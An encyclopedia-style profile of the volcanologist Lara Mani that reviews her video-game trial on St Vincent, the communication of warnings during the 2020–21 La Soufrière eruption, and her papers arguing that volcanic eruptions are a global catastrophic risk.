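# Lara Mani: From Volcanic Hazard Communication to Existential Risk Research

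## Training, jobs and the move to Cambridge

Lara Mani is a volcanic risk researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). She studies whether the methods that scientists and officials use to tell people about danger work. She began with a single Caribbean volcano and has since turned to global catastrophes. The Volcanic and Magmatic Studies Group's website profile, *Lara Mani*, describes her as a "social volcanologist". Outside the field, she is best known for a 2022 article in *Nature*, written with the volcanologist Mike Cassidy, on how poorly prepared the world is for a massive eruption. CSER lists coverage of the article in outlets including *The Times* and the French magazine *Sciences et Avenir*.

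Her work depends on a distinction between hazard and risk. A hazard is a dangerous event or process, such as a fall of volcanic ash. Risk is the harm it may do, which also depends on who and what lies in its path (exposure) and how easily they come to harm (vulnerability). Ash falling on an empty island is a hazard but poses almost no risk. Communication can't prevent an eruption, so a communicator has to work on exposure and vulnerability, for instance by teaching people what a mudflow is and when to leave.

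Global catastrophic risk (GCR) is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across the world. Existential risk is the most extreme form of GCR, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An eruption that ruined harvests on several continents would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity died out or never recovered. A serious game is a game whose main purpose is to teach or train rather than entertain. Serious games can be video games or role-plays around a table, and Mani has worked with both.

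CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and looks for ways to reduce them. Its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* for May to September 2020 listed its research areas as biological risks, extreme risks and the global environment, artificial intelligence, and the management of extreme technological risks.

### Geology, engineering and a doctorate

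In an interview, CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2020), Mani called her route to the centre "a little bit meandering". She first took a degree in geological hazards at the University of Portsmouth, where she studied landslides, eruptions, earthquakes and subsidence, and how to prevent them or limit the damage. She then worked on redevelopment projects throughout the UK as a geotechnical engineer, a specialist in how the ground behaves under and around structures. Later, wanting to push herself further academically and follow her passion for volcanology, she took a master's degree in the subject at Clermont-Ferrand in France.

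Mani began a PhD at the University of Plymouth in 2013, on what she called the more social side of volcanology. In her thesis, *Using Computer Visualisations to Educate and Communicate Volcanic Hazards to At-Risk Communities* (2018), she pointed out that the number of people living near active volcanoes was growing, and that the Sendai Framework, the 2015 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, had strengthened the case for teaching them about the danger. Agencies already gave talks, handed out maps and diagrams, and broadcast on television and radio. More recently they had tried films, comic strips, puppet shows, board games and video games, but there was little evidence that these newer media worked for the people at risk.

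That lack of evidence has shaped her career more than any particular volcano has. In the 2020 interview, she recalled noticing during her PhD that her field regularly used creative methods with little evidence to support them. So she developed a video game about the volcano on St Vincent with disaster agencies and communities on the island, and tested what its players learned. The thesis uses "video games" and "serious games" almost interchangeably. This does no harm in a study of one video game, but her later work requires the wider sense of "serious games".

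Paul Cole was her first supervisor, and Iain Stewart, Mike Phillips and Alison Stokes also supervised the thesis. Cole knew the region and its emergencies because he had directed the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, on another Eastern Caribbean island, from 2009 to 2012, according to the University of Plymouth. He had also mapped volcanic hazard and risk with geographic information systems, software for analysing data by location, before he and Mani began using video games as another way to make hazards visible. They continued to work together after her doctorate, and Cole is a co-author of the 2021 *Nature Communications* paper on the global risk from smaller eruptions, which Mani wrote at Cambridge with her CSER colleague Asaf Tzachor.

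### From volcanoes to existential risk

Mani told CSER that by the end of her PhD she had become an interdisciplinary researcher and was not sure where she fitted in the academic world. Her thesis was about volcanoes, but she measured learning and engagement in people, and much of the work had gone into designing a piece of software. She went back to industry while she looked for openings. This second spell outside academia cannot have lasted much more than two years, since Plymouth awarded the doctorate in 2018 and she was at Cambridge by January 2020.

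Early in 2020, CSER announced in its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* that it had recruited three people for A Science of Global Risk, a new project with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Mani was one of them, as a postdoctoral research associate in communication and outreach. She was to use skills she already had to gather evidence on which outreach techniques work for global risks, and to find out how better knowledge of those risks might lead to action.

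Mani said in the interview that existential risk was new to her and tangential to her work in the geosciences, but that it "felt prescient and exciting" and the centre's mixture of disciplines attracted her. She found the literature overwhelming at first and set up a reading group at the centre to get through it. Her employer published this friendly interview ten months into her job, so it was unlikely to dwell on any doubts. Her account of the move is still plausible, because CSER had a use for the combination of skills that had made her hard to place elsewhere.

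Mani's new subject made it harder to work out how to communicate risk. People on St Vincent live with an active volcano, and a researcher can ask them about ash and mudflows that they may one day have to escape. Most of the catastrophes that CSER studies have never happened, so a communicator cannot appeal to people's memories of them or reasonably wait for one to find out whether the warnings helped. Mani described her task as finding ways to communicate "high-impact low-probability events" so that people would act to prevent them or reduce their harm.

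Mani began by studying *Intelligence Rising*, the centre's existing role-playing game about possible futures of AI, and public perception of global catastrophic risks. She wanted to know how well the game drew players into conversations about AI safety and ethics, and whether it could affect their later decisions. In her work on public perception, she looked at how well people understand global catastrophic risks, how they feel about them, and whether they believe such risks could affect their daily lives. She considered the perception research an essential first step because, without it, nobody could tell which messages or tools were likely to have an effect. She also continued some of her research on volcanoes and society.

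When the interviewer asked about the main challenges facing humanity, Mani put the climate crisis first. She added that nobody could really tackle it without confronting inequality and poverty, which in her view underlie catastrophic risks more generally. Disaster researchers tend to think that the harm from an event depends as much on the condition of the people it strikes as on the event itself, so a list of dangers ranked by their chance of causing human extinction would leave out how vulnerable people are to them.

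### Job titles since 2020

Mani has held three titles at CSER, and university web pages still show all of them. She was a Research Associate from 2020 and still had that title in October 2022, when CSER published *Lara Mani awarded Runner-up in the Vice-Chancellor's Research Impact and Engagement Awards* (2022). By January 2025, CSER's staff list gave her title as Senior Research Associate. She was promoted between those dates, perhaps later in the period, since the notes to a June 2023 podcast, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Existential Risk with Lord Martin Rees, Dr. Paul Ingram* (2023), describe her as a research associate at the centre. But the notes describe Ingram the same way, and the staff list has him as a former academic programme manager, so the wording may be loose.

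Her newest title is Assistant Research Professor, which appears in the University of Cambridge profile *Dr Lara Mani*, online by May 2026. The new title almost certainly did not mark a promotion, because the university had renamed its grade 9 post, Senior Research Associate, as Assistant Research Professor in a reform of research careers. Staff moved to the new title on 1 October 2025 unless they chose to keep the old one. Mani's title most likely changed on that date, although her biography on the social network Bluesky still gave the old one that November. Her earlier move to Senior Research Associate was a promotion, from grade 7 to grade 9.

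Outdated pages explain the rest of the confusion. CSaP's *Lara Mani*, a profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, still lists her as a Research Associate. Lucy Cavendish College's *Lara Mani* has almost the same biography but gives her later title, Senior Research Associate. University of Cambridge's *Lara Mani*, on the volcanology group's site, still gave that title in August 2026. The title could now mislead readers, because the reform also reassigned it to a new, more junior post at grade 8, due to start in October 2026.

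In 2020 her post was in communication and outreach, and she meant to continue her volcanic work on the side. By September 2025 that work had become half of her job. Her CSER profile, *Lara Mani*, then listed her field as "Environmental Risk and Risk Communication" and gave about as much space to her research on eruptions as a global danger as to her research on communication.

### Committees and awards

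At CSER, Mani co-leads the research group on systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads through connected systems such as trade, food and communications. In *Global systemic risk*, Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues explain that the idea matters to a centre like hers because researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, yet these drivers of catastrophe can interact, and a small local shock can set off much larger effects elsewhere. Constantin Arnscheidt, a co-author of the report, was on the CSER staff with Mani in 2025.

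She has a similar role in Risk KAN (the Knowledge-Action Network on Emergent Risks and Extreme Events), an international network. Her CSER profile lists her as leader of the network's working group on "learning from the past for the future", but this may be out of date. WCRP's *Participants to the Risk-KAN Symposium* records that the network launched a new leadership structure at a symposium near Vienna in April 2025. In June, Mani (2025) wrote on Bluesky that she and Pia-Johanna Schweizer would co-lead a new group on systemic risk, catastrophic risk and polycrisis (several crises that feed into one another).

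Mani represents outreach and public engagement on the committee of the Volcanic and Magmatic Studies Group, a joint group of the Geological Society and the Mineralogical Society of Great Britain and Ireland. The University of Geneva lists her on the scientific committee of an international workshop, alongside members from volcano observatories and geological agencies in several countries. In June 2025 she helped launch Joining Forces, a network for risk communicators in different fields, at a conference in Stavanger, Norway.

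Mani's first notable recognition at Cambridge came in 2022, when she was one of three runners-up for the Collaboration Award in the Vice-Chancellor's Awards for Research Impact and Engagement. Her project with the Seismic Research Centre of the University of the West Indies (UWI-SRC) evaluated how the centre had communicated with the public during the 2020–2021 eruption on St Vincent. In the University of Cambridge's *The Vice-Chancellor's Awards 2022* (2022), the judges singled out how local people had trained as researchers by doing the research. When CSER announced the result, Mani also stressed this local involvement, saying the project was never meant to be one in which an outsider arrives, does a study and leaves. Stacey Edwards, who led the work for UWI-SRC, said her colleagues had learned to run such evaluations themselves.

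Two years later, the Geological Society of London gave her its Murchison Fund, which goes to early-career geoscientists for published research in "hard" rock studies. According to CSER's *Lara Mani awarded the Geological Society's Murchison Fund* (2024), the award recognised her research on global volcanic risk and her efforts to make societies more resilient to eruptions. By then she and Cassidy, of the University of Birmingham, had founded the Global Volcano Risk Alliance, a charity with the same purpose. In March 2025 Mani announced that she had won a place on ARC Accelerate, a scheme of the national funder UK Research and Innovation, which would let her concentrate on building the charity for six months.

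## Measuring what volcano education teaches

Disaster educators were already using video games when Mani began her doctorate. The United Nations disaster reduction office had made *Stop Disasters!*, which teaches children to build communities that can withstand earthquakes, floods and other hazards, and UWI-SRC had used it in its Caribbean programmes. UNESCO and the Japanese government made *Sai Fah: The Flood Fighter* after floods devastated Thailand in 2011. There was little evidence that these games worked, as was also true of the comic strips and puppet shows. Mani, Cole and Stewart built a game about La Soufrière, the volcano on St Vincent, and tested it with islanders (*Using video games for volcanic hazard education and communication*, 2016).

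Knowing more about a hazard doesn't always make people safer. Mani and colleagues cite research in which better-informed communities took no extra precautions, and other research in which people prepared less after an education programme. People may think an eruption is too unlikely to prepare for, or count on scientists to warn them in time. A quiz therefore measures knowledge, which is only an early step towards safety. Mani accepts in her thesis that her trial could not show whether anyone went on to prepare.

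St Vincent was a good place for Mani's trial. La Soufrière takes up the north of the island, and its 1902 eruption killed more than 1,500 people. The 1979 eruption killed nobody but drove 20,000 people into shelters in the south, some for as long as four months. By 2016 over half the population was under 35 and had no memory of it, and people worried more often about hurricanes and floods. Every April, UWI-SRC and the government's National Emergency Management Organisation (NEMO) mark the anniversary of the 1979 eruption with Volcano Awareness Week, giving talks in schools across the island. Richard Robertson, then UWI-SRC's director, let Mani attach her trial to it.

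### The game

In August 2014 the team held focus groups in Owia and Petit Bordel, two communities near the volcano, and sent a questionnaire to the agencies that teach islanders about it. The villagers wanted the game to show past eruptions, especially the one in 1979. The agencies wanted it to explain the three most likely hazards: ash fall, pyroclastic flows (fast avalanches of hot gas and rock) and lahars (volcanic mudflows). Both groups saw secondary school students as the main audience, and the government already gave those students laptops. Luke Christison and Cameron Micallef developed the game at Plymouth over a year.

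*St. Vincent's Volcano* opens with a three-dimensional model of the island. Players can turn it around, find their own town and lay the official hazard map over it. Robertson drew up the map in 2005, colouring the zones from red for the most dangerous to green for the least. Players then watch reconstructions of the 1902 and 1979 eruptions from one of three towns, with commentary in the style of a radio broadcast. In the next part, hazard training, they see ash fall, pyroclastic flows and lahars again and click on icons to read how each one forms and behaves. The game ends with a multiple-choice quiz, which corrects wrong answers immediately and awards a gold, silver or bronze medal.

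Mani took this order from Kolb's model of experiential learning, in which people have an experience, reflect on it, draw a general idea from it and then try the idea out. The eruptions provide the experience, the training scenes cover the reflection and the general idea, and the quiz is a chance to try the idea out.

### The 2015 trial

Mani ran the trial over six weeks between March and May 2015. She collected data from 126 students aged 14 and 15 at six schools, and from 25 adults in four towns. Everyone took a 12-question test before the session and again straight after it, with the wording and order slightly changed. Mani marked the answers out of 54 and gave extra marks for detail, which helps to explain why scores were low throughout. After removing incomplete records and suspected cheats, she had usable results from 23 adults and 73 students, 65 of whom had played the game. On average,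 the adults gained 9.3 percentage points (about five marks) and the students who played gained 8.3 (about four and a half marks).

Percentage points are an awkward way to compare people who start from different levels, since someone who already scores 80% can gain no more than 20. Mani therefore also calculated the normalised learning gain, which divides the rise in a score by the largest rise that was possible:

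normalised learning gain = (second score − first score) ÷ (100% − first score)

Students who only played the game raised their average score from 8.5% to 13.9%. They gained 5.4 of a possible 91.5 points, a normalised gain of 0.06. Students who only heard UWI-SRC's usual presentation went from 6.9% to 17.8%, gaining 10.9 of a possible 93.1 points, a normalised gain of 0.12. By these figures, students learned about twice as much from the presentation as from the game. Two other groups had both, either in one session or a week apart.

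| Session | Usable records | First test | Second test | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, presentation only | 8 | 6.9% | 17.8% | 0.12 |
| Students, game only | 19 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 0.06 |
| Students, both in one session | 20 | 7.8% | 18.0% | 0.11 |
| Students, both, a week apart | 26 | 16.8% | 25.9% | 0.11 |
| Adults, game only | 23 | 16.0% | 25.3% | 0.11 |

Readers of the 2016 paper could not have known this. Mani and colleagues pooled all 65 students who had played the game, reported an average gain of 0.09 against 0.12 for the presentation, and concluded that the two kinds of session taught similar amounts, though they called their results preliminary. But 46 of the 65 had also heard the presentation, so the 0.09 mostly reflected the game and the presentation together.

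In her thesis, Mani separated the groups and acknowledged that the outcome was the opposite of what she had expected. Her abstract is more positive, and presents the results as demonstrating "how successful the game can be as an education tool". The game was successful in the sense that 92% of the students who played it scored higher afterwards, but so did all eight who only heard the talk, and almost any lesson should raise scores on a test that follows immediately. Her narrower conclusion, that the game works best as part of a session led by an instructor, is better supported.

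The best evidence for that comes from the 26 students who had the talk and the game a week apart. They took their first test after the talk, just before they played, so their gain of 0.11 measures the game session alone. It is nearly double the gain of the students who played without hearing the talk, and this was the only statistically significant difference Mani found between groups. The talk had probably raised their starting score, too. On three questions about the hazard map, they already averaged 2.2 marks out of 3 before playing, while no other student group averaged more than 0.8. If they had known as little as the others before the talk, the talk and the game together raised their scores by about 18 points, far more than the talk did alone. But nobody tested them before the talk, and they may have been stronger students. The group that had both parts in one session gained no more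 than the group that had only the talk, which is evidence against a large benefit from the game.

All these comparisons are weak. The eight students in the presentation-only group came from a single school, as did the whole game-only group, and the other two formats were each used in two schools. Mani did not assign the formats at random. She used whichever one a school's timetable, computers and electricity supply allowed, so a difference between formats could be a difference between schools. The difference between the presentation-only and game-only groups was not statistically significant, although in her discussion Mani describes every format that included the presentation as significantly better than the game alone.

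She also had to discard 53 of the 126 student records. Thirty-one were incomplete, many because teachers took half of one class away partway through, and 22 showed signs of cheating, such as answers copied from a neighbour or word for word from Wikipedia. Mani was right to remove them, but the losses were uneven across groups. She kept all eight records from the presentation-only group but only 20 of the 59 from students who had both parts in one session.

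### Why the talk did so well

Mani had expected players to learn more because they would be more active. To check, she filmed the sessions and coded the behaviour of 12 students every 15 seconds. Those who only played the game were actively engaged, for instance by taking notes or discussing the task, in 58% of the observations. The presentation-only group mostly sat and listened, and were actively engaged in only 8%, yet they learned more. Because she observed only two students in most of the sessions, the footage is weak evidence about why, but it doesn't support the idea that more active students learn more.

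Mani's own explanation for why the game did not beat the talk was that the presenters were so engaging. Omari Graham and Clevon Ash of UWI-SRC had given such talks across the English-speaking Caribbean, and they were funny and animated. They asked students to watch their fingernails grow, to convey how slowly tectonic plates move, and described seeing the volcano on Montserrat erupt. Mani offers this as an anecdotal argument, but it affects how to read the trial. She was comparing the first version of a game with a talk that its presenters had refined for years, and the game might have beaten a duller talk. The game was also slow to load and hard to navigate, and some students found the training scenes boring. One wrote that "it is really just a presentation in a different form". Mani had asked adults what they wanted from the game but had not consulted students of the age it was for, and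 she later recommended involving them from the start.

The adults, none of whom heard the presentation, gained 0.11 from playing, nearly twice as much as the students who only played. The 2016 paper missed this too, because it compared the adults with the pooled students. But the adults had some advantages. They played in groups of seven or fewer, took as long as they liked and could ask for help. About half had degrees, and 19 of the 23 were women, largely because Mani held the sessions during working hours. No group of adults heard only the presentation, so there is no way to tell whether the game worked better for them than a presentation would have.

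The game's own quiz recorded which questions the adults got wrong. They answered correctly 60% of the time overall, but missed "What is volcanic ash?" eight times out of eleven. An instructor could use results like these to decide what to cover in the next session.

In Fancy, a town near the volcano, the reconstruction of a pyroclastic flow prompted one participant to describe the heat and noise of the "thunder cloud" that came down the mountain in 1979. Others then told their own stories of the evacuation. Mani concluded that adults should use the game in groups where they can share such experiences. This is plausible, but she had not compared such groups with adults who played without sharing their experiences afterward. She also advised researchers to prepare for the distress that a realistic simulation might cause people who had lived through an eruption.

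### The UK comparison and the test a year later

In January 2016 Mani gave the presentation and the game to students at a school in Plymouth, to see whether these methods also worked for people with no volcano nearby. The 59 students with usable records gained 4.9 points, from 18.2% to 23.0%, less than any group on St Vincent. Some of the questions were about St Vincent, such as the name of its volcano, so she re-marked both sets of tests without them. On the re-marked tests, the islanders who had played the game gained 6.6 points and the UK students gained 4.0.

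Mani took this as a sign that people at risk learn more from such sessions, and reported normalised gains of 0.12 for St Vincent and 0.04 for the UK. The first figure does not match her averages. On the re-marked test, the St Vincent students went from 8.3% to 15.0%, a normalised gain of about 0.07, compared with about 0.05 for the UK students. The difference of 2.6 points between the two groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, given how widely individual results varied. The UK students were also rowdier, perhaps because computers and games in class were more of a novelty for them. The comparison shows that the session taught something to students far from any volcano, but it is weak evidence that living near one makes people learn more.

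Mani chose a game partly because players might remember more. In April 2016 she retested 37 students at two of the St Vincent schools, but discarded 28 of the results because of cheating. By her count, seven of the remaining nine had forgotten some of what they had learned but still scored higher than before the first session. She suggested that the game could have a lasting effect. But all nine had also heard the presentation, and she retested nobody who had heard only the presentation, so the scores cannot show what the game contributed.

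Teachers, UWI-SRC, NEMO and the education ministry all told the team they would like to use the game in future sessions. In 2016 Mani and colleagues hoped to fix its faults, if they could find the money, and put it online for free. In her 2018 thesis, Mani still called it an initial version and listed changes for later ones. The case for finishing it was mixed. A year of development is expensive for a tool that, on its own, taught students less than a good talk, but people can play a game at home when Graham or Ash can't visit.

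### Who heard the warnings in 2020–21

La Soufrière began to erupt again in December 2020, slowly pushing out lava until it exploded in April 2021. UWI-SRC and NEMO had spent the previous three years working with the island's twelve northernmost communities on the Volcano Ready Community Project. According to *Responding to eruptive transitions during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière volcano*, these communities had drafted emergency plans, which became part of the national response before the eruption started.

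COVID-19 restrictions then limited face-to-face outreach, so UWI-SRC relied heavily on social media, television and radio. In *On message*, an article from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, the ministry official La Fleur Quammie said that because of months of messaging, many people in the danger zone had packed and were ready to leave before the explosions. Quammie was well placed to judge, but an official's impression cannot show which messages reached which people. Mani had faced the same problem with games and puppet shows.

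In August 2021 she and UWI-SRC carried out a large evaluation, for which Cambridge later recognised her. Stacey Edwards, who managed education and outreach at UWI-SRC, explained it on local radio. Noel (2021) reported in *The University of the West Indies Seismic Research Centre is conducting a survey* that it had three components, the last being interviews with selected stakeholders. Mani wrote up the results with Edwards, Joseph, Juman and Thomas for a Geological Society volume on the eruption. Graham, who had earlier taken part in Mani's game trial, was first author of another chapter in the volume, on science communication and Facebook.

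Radio was the most important way of reaching people across the island, but word of mouth mattered more in the communities most exposed to the volcano. The Red Cross and local disaster preparedness groups passed information to vulnerable residents and helped coordinate the evacuation. Mani and her co-authors thought the campaign itself had probably missed many elderly people, children, and people with poor literacy or little access to the internet.

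An agency that judged its campaign by audience size would therefore have put its money into radio and overlooked the channel that mattered most where the risk was highest. The Volcano Ready project may be one reason local networks in the north could do this work, in which case their success owes as much to the years before the eruption as to the campaign. UWI-SRC was evaluating its own communications, which calls for some caution, but its researchers had little to gain from concluding that they had probably failed to reach vulnerable people. The findings cover how information travelled. They don't show how many people would have stayed at home without it, which is much harder to establish.

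The eruption has become a teaching example for other volcano observatories. *The UWI Seismic Research Centre's Response to the 2020–2021 La Soufrière Eruption* (2026), a case study from IAVCEI, the international association of volcanologists, uses it to illustrate Early Warnings for All, a United Nations initiative with separate "pillars" for knowledge of risk, the spreading of warnings and preparedness. In the north of St Vincent these pillars overlapped, since some of the same local groups spread the warnings and helped people to leave.

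In November 2025, Mani published a comment in *Nature Geoscience* with seven co-authors, including Robertson, whose hazard map she had built into her game. *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises* (Mani, Barclay and colleagues, 2025) begins with the 1985 eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which killed more than 23,000 people in the town of Armero. Scientists had mapped the danger to the town weeks earlier, but the authorities did not evacuate it. Mani and her co-authors argue that communication has since become central to managing volcanic crises and that the field has developed effective tools and programmes, but that considerable challenges remain.

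## Volcanic eruptions as a global catastrophic risk

On St Vincent, Mani worked with people in danger from a nearby volcano. At CSER she has made two arguments that eruptions can also do great harm to people thousands of kilometres away. In 2021 she, Tzachor and Cole argued that a moderate eruption could do global damage if it happened beside an important trade or communication route. In 2022 she and Cassidy argued that very large eruptions, which can cool the whole planet, are frequent enough to prepare for, but that hardly anyone is preparing. The arguments need different evidence, and a reader could accept one but not the other.

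Volcanologists commonly measure the size of an eruption on two scales. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of the mass erupted, so a magnitude 7 eruption ejects ten times as much as a magnitude 6. The Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) mainly measures volume and usually gives a similar number. Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland in 2010 was a 4, Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 was a 6 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 was a 7. Volcanologists often call an eruption of 8 or above a super-eruption. Neither scale measures sulphur, which matters most for the climate. Sulphur gas that reaches the stratosphere forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight and can cool the planet for several years.

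### Moderate eruptions at pinch points

Researchers studying global volcanic threats have mostly focused on eruptions of VEI 7 and 8. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) use the term "VEI-GCR symmetry" for the underlying assumption that bigger eruptions are more likely to cause a global catastrophe. They think globalisation has weakened that link. Shipping lanes, submarine cables and flight paths now converge on a few regions for efficiency, some of them within reach of volcanoes that can produce eruptions of VEI 3 to 6. Mani and her co-authors call these places pinch points.

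Their main example is Eyjafjallajökull, whose ash closed European airspace and cost the world economy about US$5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was about 100 times larger but cost only about US$740 million in 2021 money. However, Pinatubo killed hundreds of people, while the Icelandic ash mostly stranded travellers and delayed freight.

The paper names seven pinch points:

| Pinch point | Volcanoes | What an eruption could disrupt |
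|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Tatun Volcanic Group | The Port of Taipei and the factories of TSMC, which makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips |
| China–North Korea border | Mount Paektu | Flights from Seoul to Osaka and Tokyo, and shipping in the Sea of Japan |
| Luzon Strait | Mayon, Pinatubo, Taal, Babuyan Claro | Shipping and at least 17 submarine cables |
| Strait of Malacca | Sinabung, Toba, Merapi | A passage for 40% of global trade, and flights between Kuala Lumpur and Singapore |
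| Mediterranean | Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei, Santorini | Suez Canal traffic, submarine cables and European airspace |
| North Atlantic | Katla, Hekla, Grímsvötn | Flights between London and New York |
| Pacific Northwest | Rainier, Glacier Peak, Baker | Seattle's airports and seaports, and airspace in the US and Canada |

Mani and her co-authors chose these seven places because so much depends on them, but they don't give the probability of an eruption at any of them. The omission matters most for Taiwan, where the known activity of the Tatun volcanoes ended about 200,000 years ago, although recent earthquakes suggest that they are still active. A full risk assessment would have to consider both the value of the chip factories and the chance that Tatun erupts.

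An eruption in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, could set off a landslide on the sea floor, especially if the volcano is underwater. The landslide could snap cables that connect Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. Internet connections would then fail across the region, disrupting banks and traders there and, through them, financial markets elsewhere. In 2006, an earthquake off Taiwan caused landslides that cut nine cables, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communication capacity. Eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables.

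The 2006 failure isn't evidence that an eruption would cause such landslides, because an earthquake caused those. *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*, a study of cable damage near volcanoes, makes that first step more credible. According to the study, the risk is greatest where eruptions quickly send large volumes of rock and sediment into the sea and onto steep underwater slopes. Several eruptions above VEI 4 happened in such places before there were cables nearby, so the record of past breaks probably understates the danger. But VEI 6 eruptions, the obvious candidates for causing this kind of damage, happen only once every few hundred years.

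It is harder to show that any of these failures would amount to a global catastrophe. The 2006 cable breaks caused a regional emergency that lasted for weeks, and the US$5 billion lost in 2010 was less than 0.01% of annual world output. The largest losses that Mani and colleagues quote come from another group's models of VEI 6 eruptions, the largest size that the pinch-point paper covers. One at Merapi in Indonesia could cost the world up to US$2.51 trillion over five years, and one at Mount Rainier up to US$7.63 trillion, a little under 2% of world output for the period. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with global catastrophes, considers the direct effects of ash and volcanic flows most relevant for eruptions of VEI 7 or 8, though it treats location as equally important. The pinch-point paper makes a good case that moderate eruptions can do disproportionate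 damage for their size. But for one of them to severely harm people across the world, several systems would probably have to fail together and stay broken for a long time.

The argument is still useful because governments and companies can reduce exposure, for instance by routing some cables away from a volcano, even though they cannot stop a super-eruption. Mani and her co-authors recommend that volcanologists, engineers and economists map how the systems depend on one another and trace possible chains of failure in advance.

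### The one-in-six estimate

When CSER announced the 2021 paper by Mani and colleagues, Mani said that people needed to move away from thinking about colossal eruptions destroying the world, because smaller ones were more probable. Her emphasis had changed by 2022, when she and Cassidy wrote *Huge volcanic eruptions*, a *Nature* comment that urged preparation for eruptions of magnitude 7 and above. The two positions are compatible, since moderate eruptions are far more common. In the University of Cambridge's account of the article, Mani put the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years at one in six.

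The estimate comes from ice cores. Snow falling on Greenland and Antarctica carries sulphate from eruptions, and a spike of the same age in both ice sheets usually means that the sulphur spread around the globe. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, examined three cores from each ice sheet, covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They listed 85 eruptions that left a signal at both poles and estimated that 69 of these released more sulphur than Tambora. They could not match the cores reliably for about 8,000 of those years, leaving 43,000 years of usable record. Dividing 43,000 by 69 gives one such eruption about every 625 years, the interval that Cassidy and Mani use.

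One in six and 625 years do not quite match. If eruptions happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a century is

chance = 1 − e^(−100 ÷ interval)

where the interval is the average number of years between eruptions and e is about 2.718. A chance of one in six implies an interval of about 550 years. An interval of 625 years gives a chance of 14.8%, which is closer to one in seven. Cassidy and Mani may simply have divided 100 by 625, which gives 0.16. That is the average number of eruptions per century, and it is slightly higher than the chance of at least one because some centuries have two or more.

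This discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the interval itself. Five eruptions in the past 2,500 years have released about as much sulphur as Tambora or more, which suggests an 18% chance per century by the same formula. Another ice-core study that Lin and colleagues cite found larger-than-Tambora eruptions only about once per millennium since the last ice age, or roughly 10% per century. Rougier and colleagues, who used volcanic deposits rather than ice, estimated in 2018 that magnitude 7 eruptions occur about 1,200 years apart, or 8% per century. Together, these estimates suggest a chance per century of between one in twelve and one in five. One in six is towards the high end of that range, but even one in twelve is a high probability for an event on this scale.

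Lin and colleagues also measured sulphur rather than erupted mass, so the ice cores strictly give the chance of an eruption that releases more sulphur than Tambora did, whatever its magnitude. This is more useful for assessing the risk to harvests, as Cassidy has pointed out in online discussions of his work, because a magnitude 7 eruption can release about as much sulphur as a super-eruption.

### Asteroids and the case for spending more

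Tambora is the best guide to what such an eruption might do. Cassidy says it killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and lowered global temperatures by about a degree, and that crop failures led to famine, uprisings and epidemics. The world now has eight times as many people and more than forty times as much trade. Cassidy and Mani think these trade connections could make it more vulnerable.

Mani and Cassidy compare the climate effects of a giant eruption to those of a kilometre-wide asteroid impact, but they consider the eruption hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet strike. Mani says that asteroid threats receive hundreds of millions of dollars a year, while volcano preparedness severely lacks global funding and coordination. In the *Nature* comment, she and Cassidy estimate that a large eruption would cost several trillion dollars, or more than US$1 billion a year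 when averaged over the time between eruptions. Even one trillion dollars spread over 625 years comes to US$1.6 billion a year, which is consistent with their estimate.

Cassidy and Mani also call the January 2022 eruption in Tonga a near miss. According to Eos' *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, it threw gas and ash 58 kilometres into the air but lasted only 11 hours and led to four deaths. They argue that it could have been devastating if it had lasted longer, released more ash and gas, or happened somewhere like the Mediterranean.

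The article first proposes finding the dangerous volcanoes. Volcanologists know where only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years took place, and cores from lakes and the sea floor, particularly in Southeast Asia, could help locate the rest. Monitoring is also sparse. Only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer near them, and only a third of those data reached the global database on volcanic unrest. Volcanologists have asked for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years. The article also calls for more public education, and for research into ways to counter the climate-cooling droplets that eruptions produce and to manipulate magma underground.

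The asteroid comparison is good evidence of an imbalance, but it leaves out what national and regional observatories such as UWI-SRC already spend, and it does not measure the benefit of spending more. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of several catastrophic risks, reports an estimate by Plag and colleagues that a global monitoring system would cost US$370 million a year and bring at least ten times that in economic benefits. Monitoring probably saves lives mostly near the volcano, where people can leave. A few weeks' warning would do much less for farmers on other continents, who would need food reserves or cold-tolerant crops.

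### Global catastrophe or human extinction?

A large eruption, which has a one-in-six chance of happening, would not necessarily cause a global catastrophe. The outcome depends heavily on whether people can still get food. According to one report, which Cassidy questioned online, people could in theory feed everyone after a VEI 7 eruption by rationing, moving crops and eating grain now fed to animals. Cassidy accepted the logic if countries cooperated and trade continued as normal, but he doubted that this would happen. Governments might ban food exports, and the poor might be unable to afford food even if there was enough. He knew of only one academic study of food losses after such an eruption. It estimated that one to three billion people would go without food, which he thought was probably too high.

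This disagreement is more about politics than volcanoes, and nobody has good evidence on how governments would behave. But an eruption could be a global catastrophe without leading to the worst case. Famine in several poor regions at once would be severe harm on a global scale, and the *Four New Horsemen* review also concludes that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably have globally catastrophic effects. Cassidy and Mani have good reason to call large eruptions a global catastrophic risk.

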